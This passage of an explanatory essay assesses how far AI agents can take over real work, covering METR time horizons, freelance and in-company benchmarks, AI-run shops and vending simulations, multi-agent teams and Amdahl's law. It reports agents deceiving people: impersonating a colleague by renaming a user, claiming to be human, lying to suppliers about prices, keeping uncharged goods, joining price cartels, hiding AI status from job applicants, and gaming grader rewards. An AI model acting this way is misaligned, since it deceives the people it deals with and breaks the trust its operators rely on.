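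### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that separate hard real-world work from typical test tasks, and gave each of their longer tasks one point for every factor it had. The factors include a novel situation, limited resources, surroundings that change while the agent works, and the possibility of a mistake that the agent can't undo.

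Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8%. But progress was about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. If the same is true of work in general, AI systems will reach the forecast level later on messy work, but they will still reach it. An agent whose horizon on messy work is a tenth of its horizon on clean work needs a little over three doublings to reach the horizon it now has on clean work, which would take about a year at the current pace.

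However, the tasks were only mildly messy. They averaged 3.2 on a 16-point messiness scale, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts, they also noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information that nobody had pointed out to them.

As another check, Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real repairs to large open-source programs. There the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark underestimates how long the easier repairs take people, which would make early models look worse and progress look faster. The benchmark also includes only repairs with clear descriptions and automatic tests, and passing those tests is a lower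 standard than a project's maintainers apply. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that many AI-written repairs that pass would not be good enough to merge into the main code.

Everyday office chores are messier than most programming tasks, though much shorter. The ShellBench benchmark gives agents personal errands in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date or sent by fraudsters. Its designers drew on more than 10 million real interactions between people and agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch article, GPT-6 Astra, the model whose METR horizon is about a work week, scored highest. It attempted each task three times under identical conditions, and succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

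Many of the failures involved something nobody had spelled out. In 79.5% of cases, agents overlooked that someone had to pick up a child from school. In a task about bills, they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40.3% of the time. About 10% of the attempts that got the requested result broke a safety requirement in the process, and a scoring program that checked only the result would have passed them.

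The software around the model may have caused some of the failures. One of Meta's models scored 56% in one setup and 38.1% in another. The researchers also did not test the companies' own consumer products, which might do better.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine benchmarks besides its own tasks, using human times where they existed and rougher estimates where they didn't. On competition mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of between 50 minutes and more than three hours, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the horizon was about two minutes, which is 40 to 100 times shorter, but it was growing at a similar rate.

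Driving was the main exception. The distance that Tesla's driving software covered between human interventions doubled only about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. This counts against a general trend, though the forecast concerns office work and driving is partly a physical task. Computer use counts in favour of a general trend, since it is far behind other fields but improving just as fast.

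Nearly all of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check. They cover a range of subjects, but include hardly any work where the hard part is deciding what is worth doing or judging whether the result is good.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of that kind in their November 2026 update. They chose tasks that matter for automating AI research, where scientists constantly make decisions that no program can mark as right or wrong.

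In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because the designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find tasks that depend on it, and anticipate how a model could get a high score by cheating. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

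The models' designs for new evaluations did improve. A year earlier, METR rated them "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to METR's staff. It's also unclear how badly this reflects on the models, since many of people's own ideas for new evaluations may be useless too.

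In the other task, models had to score philosophical arguments. Nobody has a program that can do this, and trained philosophers often disagree, so a perfect score may be impossible. It is fairer to compare the models with people who did the same task, and the models did worse than they did.

These ratings can't be turned into time horizons, because the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be measured in hours. They show that models' judgement is improving but not how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

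GPT-6.2 Astra has a reputation among users for the same imbalance. With the right settings, it completed every level of ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems yet has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He gets good results by arranging the work so that it requires no wisdom from the model. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

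### Does training on checkable work help with the rest?

If judgement improves along with mathematics and programming, developers can improve it by continuing to train models on tasks that a program can score. Otherwise, they need another way to train judgement.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested on a small scale whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They compared more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities, while those trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, also did well outside mathematics, including on tasks that involve little reasoning,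 such as answering questions in a conversation.

Reinforcement learning seems to transfer better than imitation. But the evidence for this comes from benchmarks with known answers, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on mathematics gets better at choosing a research question or predicting which of two designs a client will prefer.

The evidence from the leading models is mixed. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML V2, also tests programming, but models have to write their programs without external tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, and Epoch AI suggests that this may be why progress had not accelerated. If so, the benefits of this training can fail to carry over even to a different way of programming. However, Epoch AI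 had only about a year of older data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Models' improvement on METR's evaluation-design task is evidence on the other side. Unless developers trained them on that very task, some of the skill must have come from other training. This might be reinforcement learning on checkable work, but it could also be better pretraining or feedback from people.

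Developers can also avoid the need for transfer by training models directly on work that an ordinary program can't grade. A second AI model grades the work instead, for example against criteria written by experts, which provides a training reward for almost any kind of office work. The danger is that a model will learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, and what it produces may not be what the user asked for.

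### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the client's original brief and files. Three people, rather than an automatic grader, then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The agent's score is the share of projects that it passes.

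In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files or half-finished work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

METR's curve relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task, so it can be used to compare these scores with the benchmark. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about three quarters of tasks that take people 11.5 hours, the median length of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, but it completed only 21% of the projects. If all the projects were of median length, that success rate would correspond to a horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a sixteenth of its horizon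 on METR's tasks.

| Agent | Score | Rough horizon on these projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 10 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 2.5 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 7.6 hours |

By the same rough method, the best agent's horizon on paid projects grew nearly fiftyfold in about a year. The best horizon on METR's tasks grew about elevenfold over a similar period, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Agents were therefore catching up on paid projects, though some of the growth there probably came from learning to produce the right kinds of file, an improvement they can make only once.

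The index probably overstates how well AI agents would do at office work as a whole. A company can hire a freelancer only for work that it can describe to a stranger and hand over as a package, so someone has already settled much of what was unclear. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require talking with the client or working in a team. And the score doesn't count the work of checking every result closely, which a client has to do when an agent fails 59% of the time.

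### Assignments inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies give agents large amounts of ordinary work, and the companies have begun to publish the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to agents. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

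The rates vary widely by kind of work. Some figures in the table come directly from OpenAI, and others come from coverage of its report in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories that may include some of the narrower ones.

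| Kind of work | Estimated unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

This order is surprising if agents are best at work that a program can check. They did worst at code for running models, which is easy to test because engineers can measure its speed and whether its output is right. They did much better at communication, where success is partly a matter of taste. Task length may explain some of this, because writing a message or an answer usually takes less time than building infrastructure. The standard may also differ, since a slightly clumsy summary is still usable, while one mistake in the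 code that serves a model to millions of people can be very expensive.

OpenAI's researchers told the company that people are better than AI systems at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to iXBT. One of them believed his own judgement was better but had no confidence that this would stay true for long. Agents also often need close supervision, according to TechRadar, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

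Counting only unaided successes leaves out many tasks that agents help complete. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in an earlier OpenAI study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If the intervention is a two-minute correction, the researcher still saves most of a day. But interventions matter for the forecast, because someone has to be available and paying attention while the agent works.

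### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the same measure inside companies. He puts the company figure at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. He puts it at about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

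METR's own chart reached four hours at 80% success with Claude Mythos Preview, early in the year. To estimate the figure for newer models, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. The resulting estimates, roughly nine and six hours, are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

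If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would be a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace of METR's test. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

Naam notes that the *AI 2027* team had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones, but he argues that they now have real data and should use it. Others have taken up his argument. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend and the ECI as signs that very powerful AI is close. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, but Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the difference means.

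### How much of the gap is real?

Naam extrapolated the benchmark side of his comparison, but it holds up fairly well. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter. That suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, close to the nine hours that Naam's method implies.

Much of the gap comes from whose hours each side counts. OpenAI's staff work on code they know, while METR times people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the time its own staff would need, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam puts the effect at up to tenfold and rightly points out that the gap is larger, but METR's upper figure of 18-fold would explain most of it.

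Naam's figures are still closer to the truth than METR's for a company that wants to replace its own experienced staff, but they would be too pessimistic for one choosing between an agent and a new contractor for a project.

OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the success rates either way. People tend not to delegate work that they expect an agent to ruin, so the rates may be higher than they would be for all of a researcher's work. But researchers may do simple ten-minute jobs themselves because explaining them would take just as long. The ten-minute jobs that agents receive would then be unusually awkward, which would lower the rates. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that staff may have changed what they delegated as models improved.

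An automatic classifier decides which of OpenAI's tasks count as successes, and its mistakes matter most at high success rates. Suppose 5% of assignments are impossible, and the classifier wrongly fails one in ten of the rest that the agent completes. Even a perfect agent would then appear to succeed only 85.5% of the time. To score 80%, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks. On METR's curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, but reaches 94% only on tasks of less than two hours. Its 80% horizon would therefore appear to be less than a quarter of its true length. Naam's adjustment covers impossible tasks, but not necessarily the classifier's mistakes. The classifier may also accept work that looks finished but isn't.

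The result also depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The next table shows METR's curve fitted to OpenAI's two published groups of tasks, using the geometric midpoints of their lengths, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

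The 80% horizon hardly grows, much as Naam found, while the 50% horizon more than doubles. The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 24, even though the agents would be slightly worse. The 50% horizon would rise only from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 19. Naam's figure should be less sensitive because he worked from OpenAI's more detailed chart. The exact match between the two figures at 16 minutes is partly luck.

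But short tasks can make the 80% horizon imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the same is true of tasks at OpenAI, an agent that succeeds about 80% of the time at 10 minutes will do nearly as well at 25, and a small error in the success rates can shift the 80% horizon anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes.

The 50% horizon is a steadier measure. It is a little over two hours, about one-eighteenth of GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on METR's test, and familiarity with the code could still explain a gap that large. It is also close to the two and a half hours implied by the same model's score on the freelance projects, though neither calculation is precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

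From March to October, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, growing 2.6-fold. METR's best horizon doubles about every 110 days, so it would have grown almost fourfold over the same seven months. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap widened, but it widened by about half, and the horizon on real work still followed a fast exponential trend. By contrast, agents improved faster on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than on METR's tasks.

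Changes in what researchers delegate could account for the whole difference at OpenAI. If researchers gave better models harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't help settle this. OpenAI could settle it by keeping a few hundred of its March assignments, running every new model on them, and having the researchers who set the assignments grade the results.

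## Can AI take over the work of an organisation?

An OpenAI researcher who gives an agent a four-hour assignment decides beforehand that the job is worth doing and judges the result afterwards. Running an organisation consists largely of making these decisions and judgements.

Writing new software for the claims department of the insurance company in the earlier example is a long task, but a contractor could do it alone from a good description. Running the department is a different kind of job. A storm doubles the number of claims in a week, so January's plan no longer works. Much of what the head of the department needs to know is in other people's heads, such as which repair garages pad their bills. The fraud team needs the same assessors she wants for storm damage. A chain of garages demands higher rates and may be bluffing. She delegates most of the work to her staff and has to notice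 when one of them is getting it wrong. At the end of the year, the board holds her responsible for all of it, including what she delegated.

METR's test tasks don't involve other people, so even a time horizon of several work months wouldn't show that an agent could do her job. One advantage an agent would have is that it could read every file in the department in an afternoon. But the files don't contain everything, and reading them doesn't settle who gets the assessors.

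### From single workers to whole firms

OpenAI has treated this kind of work as the last stage of AI progress. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported on a five-level scale that the company had shown its staff:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Act on a user's behalf for several days |
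| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent new things |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an organisation |

The scale doesn't include an argument that level 5 will ever arrive. Its weakest part is the ordering, which suggests that each level builds on the one below, so that a system which can act for days and make discoveries has only one step left. An OpenAI model has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, which is surely level 4 work, while an AI agent in San Francisco has been losing money on a small shop. Mathematical discovery evidently doesn't require most of the abilities needed to run a shop.

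Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI, argued for automated firms in a January 2025 essay. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes its opening, where Patel complains that people imagine everyone having a very smart assistant and overlook the advantages AI systems have simply because they are digital.

Patel argues that firms run by AI systems would outgrow human ones, even if no single AI worker was much cleverer than a person. A firm today grows only as fast as it can find and train people, but a firm whose best engineer is an AI system could run a thousand copies, each with everything the original knew about the job. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. The copies could pool what they learn, whereas much of what a human employee knows is lost when she leaves. A human chief executive has to rely on summaries, but an AI one could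 run enough copies to read everything and look into every decision. The owners of a successful firm could even duplicate all of it, including the working habits that human companies find hard to pass on to a new branch.

His weakest premise is that the first worker is good enough to copy. Copying also multiplies a worker's faults, and copies are poor at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose a clerk approves one in ten of the bad contracts she sees, and a second clerk, whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, also approves one in ten. If both have to approve a contract, only one bad contract in a hundred gets through. If the second clerk is a copy of the first and misses the same contracts, one in ten still gets through.

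Sharing knowledge is also harder than the argument assumes. When today's agents work separately, they usually share their findings through written messages, which leave things out. A developer can train a later model on all the agents' records, but that requires another round of training, and the model may not learn the right lessons.

### Office work and a vending machine

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an early test of office work, TheAgentCompany, in late 2024. It places an AI agent in a simulated software firm with shared files, a project planner and a chat program in which other language models play the agent's colleagues. The test's 175 tasks include programming, personnel, finance and project management. The best agent at first completed 24% of them, and the best result rose to 30% in 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, an agent couldn't find the right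 person to ask in the chat program, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

These models are now far behind the best, so the scores are out of date. Even a perfect score would show only that AI can do employees' tasks, because the researchers had already decided what needed doing.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, tried something closer to management by giving an agent a business to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be human.

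Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius's business improved a good deal in the second phase. Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which helps staff avoid common mistakes.

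Giving Claudius a boss helped much less. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive, set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. Patel's copies have the same problem on a much larger scale. A third agent, which made custom clothing and other merchandise, did better, partly because its job was clearly separate.

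Both Claudius and Cash remained easy to fool. They were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius believed this, then mistook the vote for an election of a chief executive and announced that Mihir had won. The *Wall Street Journal* then tried a version in its newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

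People still had to stock the shelves and get the agents out of trouble with customers. Anthropic suspects that the models made many of their bad decisions because they were trained to be helpful, and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice.

### A simulated year of business

A real shop takes months to produce one result, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, to compare many models. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to keep in place, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

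In the first version of the test, from early 2025, even good models sometimes fell apart partway through. During one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The best models have largely overcome this problem, and Andon Labs finds that they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September:

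| Model | Average final balance | Computing cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about $15,500 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | about $14,400 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $11,200 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | about $10,500 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about $9,200 | $476 |

Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 earned only about $5,400.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The record has been rising almost linearly, by $822 a month. At that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, which is much slower progress than METR's doubling times suggest. But most people would probably earn less than a strong strategy could. In the first version of the test, the only person who tried it played for five hours and finished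 with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200.

Claudius was too generous to its customers, but several newer models have been too ruthless. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. When several agents ran machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so collusion may be easier to fix than false claims to suppliers.

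GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying to a supplier, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. But the score is only the money in the bank after a year, so a trick doesn't lower it if the consequences would come later. A real company could be sued for the same behaviour, and its owners would be responsible for what the agent wrote.

### A shop with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage.

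Luna could do many of the separate jobs involved in opening a shop. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg article, it found decorators online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants, though it didn't always tell them it was an AI. But it ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and it scheduled too few staff for busy weekends until it discussed the problem with them.

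The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. Luna calculated that it would have to earn about $500 a day to break even, including $250 for rent. *When an AI agent opens a new store* puts its early revenue at $2,000 in total. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, said in the same article that Luna could do each task individually but that turning a profit might need "a strategic element". In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

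These losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability. New shops often lose money, the founders signed the expensive lease themselves, and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. Andon Labs also says it wants to learn what AI can and can't do rather than make a profit.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy itself, but someone had to remind it of the policy before it did so. Every week, a manager needs to remember promises and rules that affect other people, which the simulated year in Vending-Bench hardly tests.

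Luna's authority also depends on people, because Andon Labs legally employs the staff and its human team handles personnel matters, including pay when Luna cancels a shift. Still, the project grew from one office vending machine to AI-run shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

### When do several agents do better than one?

A firm of AI workers also needs them to work well together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work.

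The teams were organised in four ways. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, they all messaged each other. In the third, they reported to a coordinator, and in the fourth, they had a coordinator but could also send each other some messages directly. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for the best of the four team designs.

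| Kind of task | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% |
| Common business tasks | 63% | 66% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% |
| Planning how to make objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% |

Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average effect was almost zero, a fall of 0.3%.

Financial analysis suited teams because it splits into parts. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often didn't get far enough with any of them.

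Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. The teams split this work, with one agent researching the recipe and another checking the materials, although both were visible at once. They spent much of their budget telling each other things they could have seen for themselves. The worst team design succeeded only 17% of the time.

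Using a team of agents also tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less room to improve and the team still had the overhead of coordination. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more of today's work. But companies will also give agents larger jobs, and teams may still be worthwhile for those.

Larger teams take more work to coordinate, partly because the number of connections grows faster than the number of agents. If every agent in a team of *n* can message every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four agents and 2,016 for 64. A coordinator reduces this to one connection per agent, but then has to read everyone's reports. The 64 agents that translated Bun mostly avoided the problem because they could work on different files. Human companies deal with it by forming departments,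 but then one department often doesn't know what another is doing.

Having a coordinator check the work also limited errors. Kim and colleagues report that teams without such checks amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

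The experiment has two limits that matter for the forecast. It compared success rates rather than how long the work took, and a firm in a hurry might accept a slightly worse result from a team that finishes much sooner. It also tested teams of at most four agents on fairly short tasks, using models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results explain why a job's structure matters, but we can't tell from them how a thousand newer agents would manage a company for a year.

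### Do existing organisations have to change first?

Even a very capable AI system changes little until organisations use it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will therefore be slow. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption as separate processes. A company that adopts AI has to reorganise its work, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. People make these changes at their usual speed, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

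Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

Early evidence from 2026 fits this view. *Firm Data on AI*, published in February by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, far less than if AI did months of work in hours.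 But most of the three years before the survey passed before agents could do long jobs, and the survey came out before this year's strongest models.

The case for slow change is weakest where it assumes that change has to come through existing organisations. A new firm could organise itself around AI without having to merge departments or retrain staff. If it was cheaper or faster, customers could switch to it while older companies were still adapting. On Patel's argument, its owners could then copy the firm. New companies could still employ people, and ten people directing agents might compete with a firm of two hundred. The survey gives this reply a little support, since younger firms were more likely to use AI.

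But the new firm has to offer something customers prefer, and Luna's shop hasn't done that. The firm also needs many of the things Andon Labs had to provide for Luna, such as a lease, permits and a legal employer. These are small obstacles for a company that sells software online, so AI-run firms could spread quickly in that market. But an AI-run insurer would need a licence and enough capital to pay large claims, however fast its agents could process them.

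## What limits how much faster a whole job can get?

Even in a firm built around AI, parts of most jobs would take as long as they do now, and those parts would take up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the work got faster. An agent can draft an application for an insurance licence in minutes, but the regulator may then need months to decide.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes time *T*, and AI does a share *p* of it *s* times faster. That share now takes *pT*/*s*, and the rest still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole job:

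1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about nine times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.009) = 9.2). Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

| Share that AI doesn't touch | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
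| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

For a hundredfold speed-up, the untouched share has to be below 1%. In a three-month job that is less than five hours.

The formula goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), he doubted that many processors would be much faster than one, because parts of every program must run one after another. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that those parts made up about 40% of a typical program, thought programmers might halve that share, and concluded that programs would never run more than five to seven times faster.

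Computers with many processors succeeded anyway, partly because people gave them bigger problems. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that someone with a thousand processors rarely wants to solve the same problem a thousand times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that AI agents likewise let a person get through more routine problems in the same time, but that the person still has to think through the new parts of each one. OpenAI used its model this way on about 4,000 mathematics problems. This helps a company that has a thousand similar jobs, but not one that needs a single job done quickly.

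The insurance company wants new claims software, a job of about 500 working hours. The hours below are invented, and each step starts after the previous one ends. Agents write and test the code 100 times faster than the programmer would.

| Step | Without AI | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Settling what the software has to do | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Writing the code | 250 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Testing and fixing | 110 hours | 1.1 hours |
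| Approvals by lawyers and security staff | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Waiting for access to the bank's payment system | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| Total | 500 hours | 144 hours |

The agents do 72% of the work almost instantly, which makes the project 3.5 times faster. Better agents would hardly help, since the other steps alone take 140 hours.

The formula underestimates the speedup if *p* is set too low. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing a design, writing it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. But agents may also help to specify, debug and check the design, which would make *p* larger. A forecast based on what AI speeds up today will be too low if AI later takes over more of the steps.

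### Steps that take their own time

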